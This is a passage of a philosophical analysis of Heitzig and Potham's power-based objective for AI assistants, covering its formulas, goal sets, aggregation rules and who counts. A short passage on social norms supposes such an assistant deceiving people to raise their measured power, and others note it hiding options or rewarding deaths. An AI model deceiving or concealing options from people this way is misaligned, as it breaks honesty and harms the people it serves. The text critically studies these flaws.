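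*Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation* (Shnayderman, 2019) defends a compromise in which freedom depends on both the physical extent and the value of people's options. It replies to Carter that we also rely on values when we measure more ordinary things. For example, we usually measure food in calories rather than by how filling it is, probably because we care about food as a source of energy and a cause of obesity. If our purposes can affect how we measure food, it is less surprising that they affect how we measure freedom.

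Carter may still be right about what the word "freedom" means. Van Hees thinks preferences matter to the value of freedom, but that we can say how much freedom somebody has without them. A designer also needs to know about the value, because the assistant will use the measure to decide how much of Ben's freedom to give up for Ana's. Comparing options by physical extent would give the designer a result that nobody could change by relabelling the options. But somebody would still have to decide that the assistant should promote physical extent, and Taylor's argument gives a good reason not to.

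### From goals to individual power

In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a goal is any condition the world might meet, represented by the set of states in which it holds. "The door is open" is a goal, and so is "the door is open and it is raining".

The first step in measuring a person's power is to give each goal a goal-attainment capability, C, between 0 and 1. If the goal already holds, C is 1. If events have ended without it, C is 0. Otherwise

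C now = γ × (expected C one step later),

where γ is a discount factor below 1, and the expectation assumes that the person is pursuing that goal. C is therefore the probability of success, reduced a little for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, someone who has a 90% chance of attaining a goal in three steps has a C of about 0.87.

Six conditions narrow this formula. C must depend only on how likely different courses of events are. It must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and it can be one only when the goal holds. Until then, C depends only on the values it might take one step later, and it rises smoothly as those prospects improve. Finally, if two prospects share a possible result, that result can't affect which of them is better. Many formulas meet all six conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for practical reasons.

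The second step combines the capabilities into individual power:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all the person's possible goals),

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Seven further conditions lead to this formula.

| Condition | What it requires | What it does to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | It matters how many goals have each level of capability, but not which goals they are | Every goal enters in the same way |
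| Monotonicity | More capability for any goal means more power, without sudden jumps | Each goal's contribution rises with C |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power | The contributions add up |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with no chance of success changes nothing | Such a goal contributes zero |
| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | ζ is greater than 1 |
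| Delay invariance | Discounting every capability equally doesn't change which situation gives more power | Each contribution is a power of C |
| Composition | If two parts of life don't affect each other and every goal combines one aim from each, the powers add up | The formula takes a logarithm |

The first three conditions closely resemble those of Pattanaik and Xu, and the result is again a count, except that a goal the person can attain only some of the time counts as a fraction. Foster had suggested that the counting theorem might extend to partly available options, with a similar additive formula. The new measure handles unreliable options much better than a plain count does, but it also treats goals as interchangeable because it assumes neutrality.

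The value of ζ determines how much reliability matters. Suppose Ben could have either four goals that he is certain to attain or ten that he attains 60% of the time. The ten goals give him more power if ζ is 1, because 10 × 0.6 = 6, but less if ζ is 2, because 10 × 0.6² = 3.6. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2 because of a symmetry. The formula then gives 2 bits for full control over four outcomes and −2 bits if one of the four occurs at random whatever the person does (leaving the person's present state out of the count). This reason is elegant, but someone who prefers many uncertain chances to a few safe ones could fairly reject it.

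### Who writes the list of goals

The formula needs a list of possible goals, or goal set. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal in the set. This coverage condition prevents a designer from leaving out part of the world and ensures that nobody's power falls below zero. But it is a weak condition. A goal set whose only goal holds in every possible state would satisfy it, and everyone would then have 0 bits of power whatever happened.

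Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that nobody has to collect data about a particular person. They also warn that designers could misspecify or manipulate the goal set by dividing some goals into many more versions than others, or by defining some much more broadly. Under neutrality, a designer may not give one goal more weight than another, but listing a goal in four versions has much the same effect. A list learned from text might do this by accident if it contained dozens of goals about advancing a career and only one about being left in peace.

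Their remedy is to drop the separate list and make every possible state of the world a goal. The assistant then takes its goals from its world model, the internal model it uses to predict what will happen. Whether this removes the judgement depends on whether the world model can be divided into states in only one way. We can test this on Ben's four options under policy B, using their formula with ζ = 2 and ignoring the discount. His current state counts as a fifth goal, so he starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

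| How the world model describes Ben's four options | Ben's power |
|---|---|
| Four final states | 2.3 bits |
| Each divided in two by a detail that he controls | 3.2 bits |
| Each divided in two by the toss of a coin | 1.6 bits |
| Each preceded by its own halfway state, such as a half-open door | 3.2 bits |

Ben can do the same things in all four rows. Recording a detail that he controls raises his power, as before. Recording a detail that he doesn't control leaves channel capacity unchanged but lowers his power, because he can reach each of the more specific states only half the time. Even describing the opening of a door in two stages raises his power by almost a bit. The remedy therefore moves the judgement into the world model.

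That is still an improvement, because a designer who wanted to favour Ana could no longer add goals to her list and would have to distort a model that the assistant also uses to predict events. We can check those predictions and correct the model when they are wrong. But accuracy doesn't settle what a model should record or in how much detail, since a coarse model and a fine one can both correctly predict everything they describe. The Disempower-Grid researchers recorded only where people could stand, and a model like that would not count the ability to have a private conversation. Heitzig and Potham list the level of detail among the choices that could lead to convenient but inaccurate models. Two designers who accept the same facts could justify different policies if one models Ana's work in fine detail and the other does the same for Ben's home life.

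### Options to harm or control others

Neutrality also means that the ability to poison a well counts as much as the ability to dig one. Heitzig and Potham rely on the assistant's foresight to discourage harm. It will give someone the means to hurt themselves only if it expects that they won't, because an injury would reduce their power later. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be even more reluctant to provide the means to hurt others, because their rule for combining people's power gives extra protection to those who have less.

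How well this works depends on the goal set. Suppose Ana and Ben have six options each under policy C, all of Ben's require him to leave the house, and the assistant could give Ana a key that locks him in. The key gives her a seventh option, worth 0.22 bits. To estimate the key's effect on Ben, the assistant averages over all the goals Ana might have. If one in ten of those goals would lead her to lock the door, Ben loses 0.30 bits, and an assistant that adds up both people's bits withholds the key. If only one in twenty would, he loses 0.15 bits, and the assistant gives Ana the key. A designer could therefore make the key acceptable by adding harmless goals to Ana's list.

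A designer could remove harmful goals from the list so that nobody gets credit for being able to achieve them. But the assistant uses the same list to predict what Ana might do. If the list left out locking Ben in, the assistant would miss the danger that the key poses to him. The designer would therefore need one list of goals that deserve credit and another of goals that people might have. Writing the first would mean deciding which harms to exclude, and people disagree about many of them. Going on strike harms an employer and opening a cheaper shop harms its competitors, but many people value the freedom to do either.

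Some philosophers would say that the key reduces Ben's freedom even if Ana is certain never to use it, because he can then go out only as long as she allows it. A measure based on likely outcomes misses this kind of domination, because Ben loses almost no power by that measure if the assistant is confident that Ana will leave the door open. Cote (2021), in *Measuring freedom, and its value*, develops a measure that includes how far people would keep their options if circumstances were different. Heitzig and Potham leave one person's ability to affect another's power for later research.

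### Predicting what people would do with their options

Individual power is based on a model of human behaviour that allows for people's mistakes, which channel capacity leaves out. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as it could, but Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would stop before the options overwhelmed people.

In the paper's example, a person with a menu of k options picks the one they want with probability b / (b + k − 1), where b is higher for people who choose more accurately. When ζ is 2, a person has the most power with b − 1 options. If Ana's b is 20 and Ben's is 7, the assistant should offer her 19 options and him 6. Giving Ben 19 would lower his power from about 1.0 bit to 0.6, because he would choose wrongly so often. A shorter menu could be a kindness to someone who finds long ones confusing. But if the assistant has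 underestimated Ben, it will hide 13 options that he could have handled, and he may never find out.

How accurately someone chooses is largely a question of fact, and an assistant can learn about it by watching them. This is harder for goals the person has never pursued, but the formula needs a prediction for every goal on the list. The designer also has to decide whether to count what people could do if they tried or what they probably would do. Laziness and bad habits lower a person's power under the second approach, but not everyone would agree that an assistant should treat these as obstacles like a locked door.

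The same world model includes social norms. Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming that people sometimes act out of habit, and that their habits and their expectations of others reflect the norms around them. They describe these as the only parts of the world model that depend heavily on meaning. The assistant then has a reason to respect useful norms, such as which side of the road to drive on, because people can do more when others behave as they expect. It may also have a reason to deceive people, because if false beliefs about one another would help them cooperate, encouraging those beliefs could increase their power. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty to discourage this.

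Other norms hold people back. Suppose Jill lives in a society that considers engineering unsuitable for women, and an assistant could get her a place to study it. If the model predicts that she would have only a 10% chance of going through with it even if she wanted to be an engineer, the place adds 0.01 to the sum in the formula (with ζ = 2). With a 90% chance, it would add 0.81. The lower figure might well be more accurate, and an assistant that used it would have little reason to get her the place and more reason to widen her choice of jobs that her neighbours approve of. Or it might try to weaken the norm, since that would raise her chances and those of many other women. Some people would welcome an AI system that tried to change their society's customs, and others would strongly object. Better predictions of Jill's behaviour wouldn't settle which of them the designer should listen to.

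## How much weight each person gets

Once a designer has decided which options count, each policy gives Ana and Ben a definite amount of power. To choose between the policies, the assistant also needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns several people's power into one number. Three simple rules lead to three different choices from the same facts.

### Three simple rules

| Rule | Policy A (32 and 1 options) | Policy B (16 and 4) | Policy C (6 and 6) | Choice |
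|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up options | 33 | 20 | 12 | A |
| Add up bits | 5 | 6 | 5.17 | B |
| Count only the bits of whoever has fewer | 0 | 2 | about 2.6 | C |

Converting options to bits can change which policy has the highest total, unlike converting miles to kilometres, which multiplies every distance by the same number. Bits are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the numbers of options. Policy B has the most bits because 16 × 4 = 64, which is more than 32 × 1 = 32 or 6 × 6 = 36.

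Multiplying favours people who have few options. A second option for Ben doubles the product, while a 33rd option for Ana raises it by only 3%. A designer who adds up bits has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that Ben's second option is worth as much as 32 more options for Ana. The usual reasons for measuring power in bits don't support this decision, because they concern one person at a time. They explain why the bits from separate parts of Ana's life add up to her total, but not why we should add her bits to Ben's.

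A better reason is that extra options may be worth less to people who already have many. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, lists some drawbacks of more choice: people have to gather more information, they regret the good options they turned down, and they give in to temptation more often. These drawbacks support some curve that flattens out, but not a logarithm in particular. Most of the evidence comes from small decisions, such as which jeans to buy, and Schmidt doubts that we can learn much from it about a person's freedom as a whole.

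A designer could also weight each person's bits differently before adding them up. If Ana gets a share w of the total weight and Ben gets the rest, policy A scores 5w, policy B scores 2 + 2w, and policy C scores about 2.6 whatever w is. The assistant chooses A if Ana's share is above two thirds, C if it is below about 0.29, and B in between. The joint objective tested in Disempower-Grid set w to one half.

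These weights are assigned to particular people, so somebody has to decide how much Ana's empowerment counts compared with Ben's. The alternative is to make each person's weight depend only on how much power they have.

### From conditions to a formula

Heitzig and Potham take this second approach. Their formula for the aggregate power of a group at one moment is

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

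where I is a person's individual power in bits and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets the rule's inequality aversion, meaning how strongly it favours those with less power. For someone with k certain options, 2^(−ξI) equals 1/k^ξ, which works as a penalty for having few options. When ξ is 1, the penalty is 1 for a person with one option, 1/2 for a person with two, and 1/32 for a person with 32. The assistant ranks policies by the total penalty, and the lowest total is best. The logarithm in front changes the scale of the result but not the ranking.

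Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. One of these, *individualism*, is that the aggregate depends only on each person's individual power, which leaves out what people can do only as a group. Schmidt discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which ten people are locked in a room. Any of them can unlock the door and leave, but it then locks for good. Each person is free to leave if nobody else tries to, but only one can go. Schmidt still defends adding up individual freedom, partly because all the benefits of freedom ultimately go to individuals. Heitzig and Potham's measure captures some of the problem, since it allows for the chance that somebody else will reach the door first. They also mention that a designer could measure the power of groups directly, which a trade unionist might insist on.

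*Anonymity* means that it matters how many people have each amount of power, but not who they are. This rules out giving Ana more weight because she is the user, or giving a bystander no weight. A customer who has paid for a personal assistant might well object to getting no more weight than a bystander.

The aggregate must also rise whenever anyone gains power and nobody loses any, and it must do so without sudden jumps. The first requirement excludes the rule that counts only whoever has fewer bits, because a gain for Ana would not raise the aggregate while Ben has fewer. Some egalitarians would reject this requirement because they think a gain that goes only to the person already ahead can make things worse.

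*Independence* means that people who have the same power under two policies can't affect which policy is better. Suppose a third person, Cara, has the same power under B as under C, and an egalitarian assistant scores each policy by adding up everyone's bits and subtracting half of the gap between each pair of people. If Cara has 4 bits, B scores 8 and C about 7.8, so the assistant chooses B. If she has 2 bits, B scores 6 and C about 6.6, so it chooses C. An egalitarian could defend this switch. When Cara has as much power as Ana has under B, C leaves two people behind her instead of one, but when Cara has little power, C brings all three close together. Independence excludes any rule that depends on such gaps.

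With these conditions in place, the aggregate has to depend on a sum in which each person's power goes through the same curve. *Delay invariance* then narrows down the curve. If everything takes longer and every capability shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of policies must stay the same. Because power is a logarithm, such a delay takes the same number of bits from everyone. Heitzig and Potham's proof shows that this leaves three families of rules, which add up

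- positive powers of people's option counts (adding up options belongs here),
- logarithms of their option counts (adding up bits), or
- penalties that shrink as their option counts grow.

Delay invariance rules out the popular view that fairness requires everyone to have enough first. Suppose an assistant ensures that everyone has at least 2 bits if it can, and then chooses the policy with the highest total. Policies B and C both meet the minimum, so it chooses B. If a delay reduces everyone's empowerment by half a bit under every policy, Ben falls to 1.5 bits under B, and the assistant switches to C. A defender of minimum standards would say it should switch, because the delay has pushed Ben below the minimum.

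Heitzig and Potham use three more conditions to favour people with less power. *Disempowerment focus* means adding a person with unlimited power to the group leaves the aggregate unchanged. The *Pigou–Dalton* condition, which comes from the economics of inequality, means moving some power from a person with more to a person with less raises the aggregate, as long as the first person doesn't end up with less than the second. *Limited trade-off* means some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

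Adding up bits violates each of these conditions. A transfer of one bit from Ana to Ben leaves the total the same, but Pigou–Dalton requires it to raise the aggregate. A large enough gain in bits can make up for any loss, which limited trade-off doesn't allow. And a person with unlimited power would outweigh everyone else in the total.

Heitzig and Potham use either Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off to complete the derivation, but neither is needed. Disempowerment focus requires each person's contribution to level off as their power grows, and only the penalties do that. A designer who accepts this condition along with the earlier ones has therefore already accepted inequality aversion, even though the condition seems to concern only an imaginary all-powerful person.

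People who care most about total options would reject all three. They could point out that when one person loses a bit and another gains one, the number of options lost rarely equals the number gained. For example, Ana loses 16 options when she goes from 5 bits to 4, while Ben gains only one when he goes from 0 bits to 1.

### How much inequality aversion

The conditions require ξ to be above zero but don't fix its value. The table gives the total penalty under each policy for two values of ξ.

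| Inequality aversion | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 1 | 1.031 | 0.313 | 0.333 | B |
| ξ = 2 | 1.001 | 0.066 | 0.056 | C |

The top-ranked policy switches from B to C at a ξ of about 1.36, while A ranks last at every positive ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the ranking approaches the one given by adding up bits. As ξ grows, the person with the least power matters more and more, until hardly anyone else affects the choice. Two designers could accept every condition and every fact about Ana and Ben, but if one set ξ to 1 and the other set it to 2, their assistants would choose different policies.

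A person's fairness weight is how much a small gain in their power adds to the aggregate, compared with the same gain for someone else. Under this rule, someone who is d bits behind has 2^(ξd) times the weight of the person ahead, so a higher ξ gives more relative weight to the person behind. Ben is two bits behind Ana under policy B, so a small gain for him counts 4 times as much as the same gain for her when ξ is 1, and 16 times as much when ξ is 2. Under policy A he is five bits behind, so his gain counts 32 times as much when ξ is 1, and 1,024 times as much when ξ is 2.

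Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their 2025 paper and described what this means for people who already have many options. If one person with 100 options loses one, an assistant can make up for this by giving two more to someone else with 100, or five more to someone with 200. Their 2026 paper doesn't recommend a value for ξ.

The rule makes much less moderate trades than these when people start far apart. Under policy A, Ana has 32 options and Ben has one. Suppose the assistant could take away half of Ana's options to give Ben some chance of attaining a second goal. If it added up bits, it would do this only if Ben were certain to succeed. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, with their recommended setting for reliability, it would do so for any chance above about 18% when ξ is 1, or about 4% when ξ is 2. Many people who want the assistant to help Ben first would still think Ana loses too much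 for too little gain to Ben. The problem is worst if Ben's power is very hard to increase, because his fairness weight then stays high and the assistant keeps taking away other people's options for tiny improvements in his power.

How the rule divides a resource also depends on how useful small amounts of it are. If each unit gives a person the same number of bits, Heitzig and Potham's assistant divides the resource equally. They think this assumption is realistic for money that people can use to pay others to make independent choices for them. If the resource is useless unless one person has all of it, the assistant gives it all to one person.

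Schmidt describes an example about fairness from the philosopher John Broome. Someone has to go on a mission that will probably kill them, and one candidate would do the job better than the rest. Sending that person produces the best result, but Broome thinks each candidate is owed a fair chance of staying at home. Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses actions at random, with better ones more likely, so two equally good recipients would have equal chances of getting the resource. But this randomness is there to guard against errors in the measure of power. If designers became more confident in the measure and reduced the randomness, a slightly more capable recipient would get the resource nearly every time.

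### Protecting a person's last bit

Suppose that one person and k others each have one bit of power, meaning a choice between two options, and that the assistant could help the others by taking away the first person's only choice. Heitzig and Potham show that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others, however large, can justify this.

The proof starts with k + 1 people who each have a penalty of 1/2^ξ, so the total is (k + 1)/2^ξ. When the first person drops to a single option, that person's penalty becomes 1. The others' penalties can shrink but never reach zero, so the new total is always above 1. If k + 1 is at most 2^ξ, the old total was at most 1, so the change increases the total penalty.

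| Inequality aversion | Number of other people whose gains can never outweigh one person's last bit |
|---|---|
| ξ = 1 | 1 |
| ξ = 2 | 3 |
| ξ = 20 | about a million |

The numbers are higher when the others start with more power, because their penalties are already small. When ξ is 1 and the others have 16 options each, even unlimited gains to eight of them can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice.

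Heitzig and Potham accept that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, citing Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996). Under this principle, some choices belong to a person, and benefits to other people don't justify taking them away. The principle is attractive because most of us would hesitate to take away somebody's last real choice so that people with plenty of choices could have more.

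But the formula doesn't protect rights in that sense. When ξ is 1, an assistant may not take away Ben's last choice to benefit one other person who has two options, but it may do so to benefit two such people. Suppose Ben and two others each have two options, for a total penalty of 1.5. If Ben drops to one option and the others each rise to five, the total falls to 1.4, so the assistant goes ahead. Raising ξ protects Ben against larger groups, but it also makes the assistant give up more of other people's power for small gains to whoever has least.

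The formula doesn't treat the last bit as special either, because delay invariance makes the same result hold at every level of power. If everyone has 2,048 options and ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can justify reducing somebody to 1,024. Losing half of 2,048 options is very different from losing one's only choice, so an appeal to minimal rights can't justify giving it the same protection.

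Rights can enter in other ways. Pattanaik and Suzumura describe them with game forms, which set out what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions. Ben's right to choose his own religion is then part of the rules about who decides what, so protecting it doesn't depend on giving his choice enough weight. *How to Take Rights Seriously*, a paper on economic development, treats minimal rights as limits on measurable indicators, such as floors guaranteed to every generation, and takes the resulting loss of welfare into account when setting them. A designer could similarly guarantee everyone a floor of one bit, which would exclude policy A and leave some other rule to choose between B and C.

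Absolute floors can also have drawbacks. Schmidt imagines that 10 units of freedom are enough, and compares two distributions. In the first, four people have exactly 10 units each. In the second, three of them have 100,000 each and the fourth has 9. An assistant that put the floor before everything else would choose the first, and Schmidt finds it hard to believe that this is better overall. If we read the units as bits, Heitzig and Potham's rule chooses the second distribution when ξ is 1. When ξ is 2, it narrowly chooses the first, because the number of people who gain is exactly the three given in the table above. Raising ξ to protect people more securely therefore produces the result Schmidt objects to in floors.

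### Equal, maximal or sufficient freedom

Political philosophers disagree about how to distribute freedom for much the same reasons. *The Distribution of Freedom* (1999), a chapter of Carter's book *A Measure of Freedom*, considers several principles: making the total as large as possible, giving everyone the same amount, giving everyone the largest equal amount possible, and giving as much as possible to whoever has least. In our example, the first principle leads to A or B, depending on whether we count options or bits, and the others lead to C.

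Equality is attractive if people have an equal claim to respect. But Carter told Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, that if equality were the only principle, it would be just for everyone to have very little freedom. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner avoids this problem by arguing that the total amount of freedom in a group is fixed, so one person's loss is always another's gain. Carter disagrees, and Schmidt quotes a counterexample in which two people share a room with ten spaces, each big enough for one person. If they divide the room in half, each can use five spaces. If they share the whole room, each can use nine, because the other person occupies only one. Ana and Ben's totals also differ between policies, so an assistant that pursued only equality might reduce some people's empowerment without increasing anyone else's.

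Schmidt thinks freedom includes natural abilities, and points out that levelling down would then be drastic. Giving everybody the same abilities would mean stopping an opera singer from singing difficult pieces because few others can. Giving everybody the same amount of freedom wouldn't require identical abilities, but if equality came first, it would still be better for two people to have 5 units each than for one to have 1,000 and the other 1,005. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, any gain is an improvement when nobody loses, so the rule never levels down in this way.

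Schmidt also doubts that any amount of freedom counts as enough. When cheap flights spread in Europe, people who could already travel gained something worth having, even if they hadn't lacked anything essential. And if "enough" means just enough to escape deprivation, it would be odd for our reasons to help someone to weaken suddenly once a barely noticeable benefit takes them past that point. Schmidt thinks these reasons weaken gradually as people gain more freedom.

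Schmidt's own proposal adds up people's freedom on a curve that gives less value to each further unit, based on the idea that freedom is worth less to those who already have a lot. It then subtracts a penalty for inequality, to reflect fairness between people. If we use bits for the curve and subtract b times the gap between Ana and Ben, the assistant chooses B when b is below about 0.41 and C when it is higher. Schmidt doesn't fix the size of the penalty, just as Heitzig and Potham's conditions don't fix ξ.

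The two approaches can disagree when the outcome is uncertain. Schmidt uses another example from Broome, adapted here to measure freedom in bits. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether Ana gets 2 bits and Ben 4, or the other way round. In another, it decides whether both get 2 or both get 4. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, but only the first is certain to leave one with less than the other. Schmidt thinks that fairness favours the second. Heitzig and Potham's rule gives both gambles the same average penalty, so they tie if the assistant goes by that average. With the settings from their 2025 simulation, the assistant would slightly prefer the first gamble because those settings discourage variation in the total, which is odd for a rule that is supposed to reduce inequality.

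### Desert, responsibility and need

Anonymity also prevents the assistant from considering why people have as much power as they do. Suppose Ben has only one option because he is in prison for attacking Ana. With Ana at 5 bits and ξ at 1, a small gain in power for him counts 32 times as much as the same gain for her. The assistant would consider whether he might attack someone else after his release, since that would reduce the victim's power, but it would not consider whether he deserves to be in prison. People who think punishment should only prevent future harm would welcome this. Others would think the assistant had misunderstood what a prison sentence is for.

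Responsibility raises a similar problem. If Ana spends four years training as an electrician while Ben spends his savings on travel, Ana may end up with 16 options and Ben with four. The rule gives Ben the same extra weight it would give him if he had lost his other options in an accident. People who think we should bear the consequences of our own choices, but not of bad luck, would treat the two cases differently. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick would object more fundamentally. As Schmidt explains, they connect freedom with moral rights that limit how far others may interfere with a person's life. On that view, the assistant must not take away options that Ana has a right to, even if doing so would improve the overall distribution.

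Schmidt sets aside what people deserve by stipulation, and suggests that without it they have a claim to equal shares. A designer can't simply do the same, because an assistant will meet people who have earned or forfeited things, and leaving desert out of the formula means treating it as irrelevant.

The rule handles need somewhat better. A person who can't walk and has no wheelchair has less power than others, so the assistant already has a strong reason to get them one. But some needs have little to do with how many options a person has. Carter (1995), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, distinguishes being free to do a particular thing from having a certain amount of freedom. Ana and Ben might each have 16 options, but only Ana's include treatment for chronic pain. If Ben's pain doesn't stop him from pursuing his goals, the rule treats him as no worse off than Ana and would count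 the treatment only as a 17th option. Giving more weight to people in pain would break anonymity, and giving more weight to the goal of relieving pain would break the neutrality between goals that Heitzig and Potham require. *Real freedom and distributive justice* raises the more general question of whether freedom, in any sense, is the right basis for comparing people.

### Comparing one person's bits with another's

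All of these rules assume that we can compare Ana's power with Ben's. Economists have long worried about similar comparisons of utility. A person's utility function describes which outcomes they prefer and how strongly, but multiplying all its numbers by 1,000 gives a function that describes the same preferences equally well. The sum of Ana's utility and Ben's therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each of them. Maximising the total would also mean giving everything to a "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets far more utility from whatever it receives than anyone else would.

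Heitzig and Potham reply that their measure avoids these problems because goal-attainment capability has a natural scale from 0 to 1. We can't multiply Ben's capabilities by 1,000, because nobody's chance of success can exceed 1.

This is a good reply for single goals. If Ana and Ben both have a 90% chance of opening a door, the two figures mean the same thing. The penalties also prevent anyone from becoming a "power monster", since a person's claim on further help shrinks as their power grows.

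But individual power is a sum over many goals, with no natural upper limit. Two people who are equally capable of attaining every goal they share can still differ in power if one has more goals. The scale from 0 to 1 lets us compare Ana's chance of attaining a goal with Ben's, but it doesn't determine whether one of her goals should count as much as one of his.

How much this matters depends on the rule. Dividing each of Ben's outings into a morning and an afternoon version didn't affect an assistant that adds up bits, which only compares gains and losses, but it did affect one that helps whoever has less, which has to compare levels. Heitzig and Potham's rule needs both kinds of comparison, so it is more exposed to mistakes than adding up bits.

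Under their rule, dividing Ben's outings in this way cuts his penalty by half when ξ is 1 and by three quarters when ξ is 2. In the second case, the assistant switches from policy C to policy B because the longer list makes Ben appear to need less help. The new list has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying Ben's penalty by a quarter and leaving Ana's unchanged. Anonymity would prevent a designer from writing that multiplier into the formula, but it doesn't prevent the description of Ben's afternoons from having the same effect.

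## Who is included

To rank policies by several people's power, an assistant needs a list of those people. Heitzig and Potham take this list as given. Anonymity, their condition that it must not matter who has which amount of power, applies only to people on the list. A designer can therefore give Ben no weight by leaving him off the list, without breaking any of their conditions.

Suppose the choice between policies A, B and C also affects Cara, who has 8 options under A and B and 16 under C. The table gives the total penalty when ξ is 1, and the lowest total is best.

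| Who is on the list | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.167 | A |
| Ana and Ben | 1.031 | 0.313 | 0.333 | B |
| Ana, Ben and Cara | 1.156 | 0.438 | 0.396 | C |

Under the independence condition, someone who has the same power under every policy can't affect the ranking at any one moment. A designer could therefore list everyone in the world without the people unaffected by the decision changing that ranking. But the designer would still have to decide who counts as "everyone" and whether the measure gives a sensible figure for all of them.

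### Moral standing and measurement

A being has moral standing if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Whether it has moral standing is a separate question from whether an assistant can measure its power.

The dispute over people who don't use the assistant is about standing, here meaning only whether they have a claim on this assistant. Hardly anyone denies that they matter, and the assistant can measure their power as it measures the user's. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. The occupants may prefer to go fast, while almost everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. In one study Baum cites, energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed, which is a large difference across all the world's cars.

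The same question about standing applies to foreigners. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius describes the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built just across the water from Copenhagen. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site and Danes had almost no say, although they would probably have suffered most from a serious accident. If the assistant's model describes distant people in less detail, the assistant may also fail to measure some of what they lose.

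Children clearly should be included, and Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but their power is difficult to measure. Young children can attain few goals by themselves, so a small gain for a child counts much more than the same gain for a parent. This extra weight seems right for food and schooling, but it can also count against bedtimes and compulsory piano practice, which reduce what a child can do. Whether the assistant supports such rules depends largely on how far ahead it looks, because most of a child's power lies in the future.

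Measurement is also a problem for people with severe cognitive disabilities, with more serious consequences. Heitzig and Potham's rule would give a high fairness weight to someone who can't understand or pursue most goals, because that person has little power. But a high weight helps only if the assistant can change the person's power. If empowerment is measured as channel capacity, someone who is permanently unable to act has zero empowerment whatever the assistant does, so Salge and Polani's robot would have no reason to keep this person alive. Most people with severe disabilities can influence something, for example by refusing food or calling a carer, so the assistant would have some reason to help them. But it would value their comfort and company only for the effect on what they can bring about.

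Some philosophers doubt that future people have any claim on us, but Baum argues that leaving them out risks an extreme injustice, because they could vastly outnumber everyone alive now. Their power is hard to measure because we don't know who they will be, and the assistant's own choices may affect who is born. A separate choice is whether their power should count for less because it lies far in the future.

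Animals also raise both. Channel capacity applies to any creature that acts and perceives, so an assistant could estimate a hen's empowerment, although a list of a hen's possible goals would be largely guesswork. Suppose a farmer has 32 options and each hen has two. When ξ is 1, an assistant with all of them on its list would leave the farmer only one option in order to give six hens a third option each. An assistant that added up bits instead would make the same trade for nine hens. Few people who think hens matter would accept this, so a designer who included hens would probably want to give each one less weight than a person, which would violate anonymity. Two designers could also agree about everything a hen can do and still disagree about whether to include it.

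Digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have interests of their own, also raise both questions. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg discuss their standing in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022). They conclude that the main principles of democratic inclusion don't rule out AI systems, but that a system would need to be capable of the right kind of agency and have interests that deserve concern. They are unsure whether any system ever will meet these conditions. Existing systems pursue goals, which gives them interests in a very thin sense, but by that standard viruses have interests too. An assistant can't tell whether a system has interests that deserve concern by measuring its power, because a chess program has many possible moves whether or not anything matters to it.

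Measuring digital minds also requires a way to count them. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one program, the designer has to decide whether to add one entry to the list or 1,000.

### When the number of people changes

Suppose two people have 3 bits of empowerment each, and a third person with 3 bits joins them without changing what the others can do.

| Rule | Two people | Three people | The third person counts as |
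|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 6 | 9 | a gain |
| Average bits | 3 | 3 | neither |
| Heitzig and Potham's aggregate (ξ = 1) | 2 | about 1.42 | a loss |

Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, a person with 3 bits of power has a penalty of 1/8. Adding a third such person to a group of two raises the total penalty from 1/4 to 3/8, which lowers the aggregate. Adding anyone else with finite power also lowers it, because every penalty is above zero. Even someone with 1,024 options would lower the two-person aggregate slightly, from 2 to 1.99.

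This is a calculation from Heitzig and Potham's formula, which they state for a fixed population. They acknowledge that population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist, and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties when an assistant affects very many people. The result also follows from two of their conditions. By disempowerment focus, adding a person with unlimited power leaves the aggregate unchanged. The other condition requires the aggregate to rise and fall with each person's power, so reducing the added person's power to any finite amount lowers the aggregate.

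Adding people to the list lowers the score considerably. If n people have k options each and ξ is 1, the aggregate is log₂(k/n), so eight people with eight options each score the same as one person with only one option. If two people have eight options each and a third person with eight is added, the first two would each need 16 options to keep the score unchanged. With nobody on the list, the total penalty is zero, which is the best possible score.

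It therefore matters whether people stay on the list when they die. Suppose one of the two people, who have 3 bits each, dies. If the designer keeps that person on the list with 0 bits, the aggregate falls from 2 to about −0.17. If the designer lists only living people, it rises to 3, and the death counts as an improvement. Births cause a similar problem. An assistant that helps a government plan housing or childcare could influence how many children people have. If each birth added someone to the list, Heitzig and Potham's rule would give the assistant a reason to favour fewer births, while adding up bits would give it a reason to favour more.

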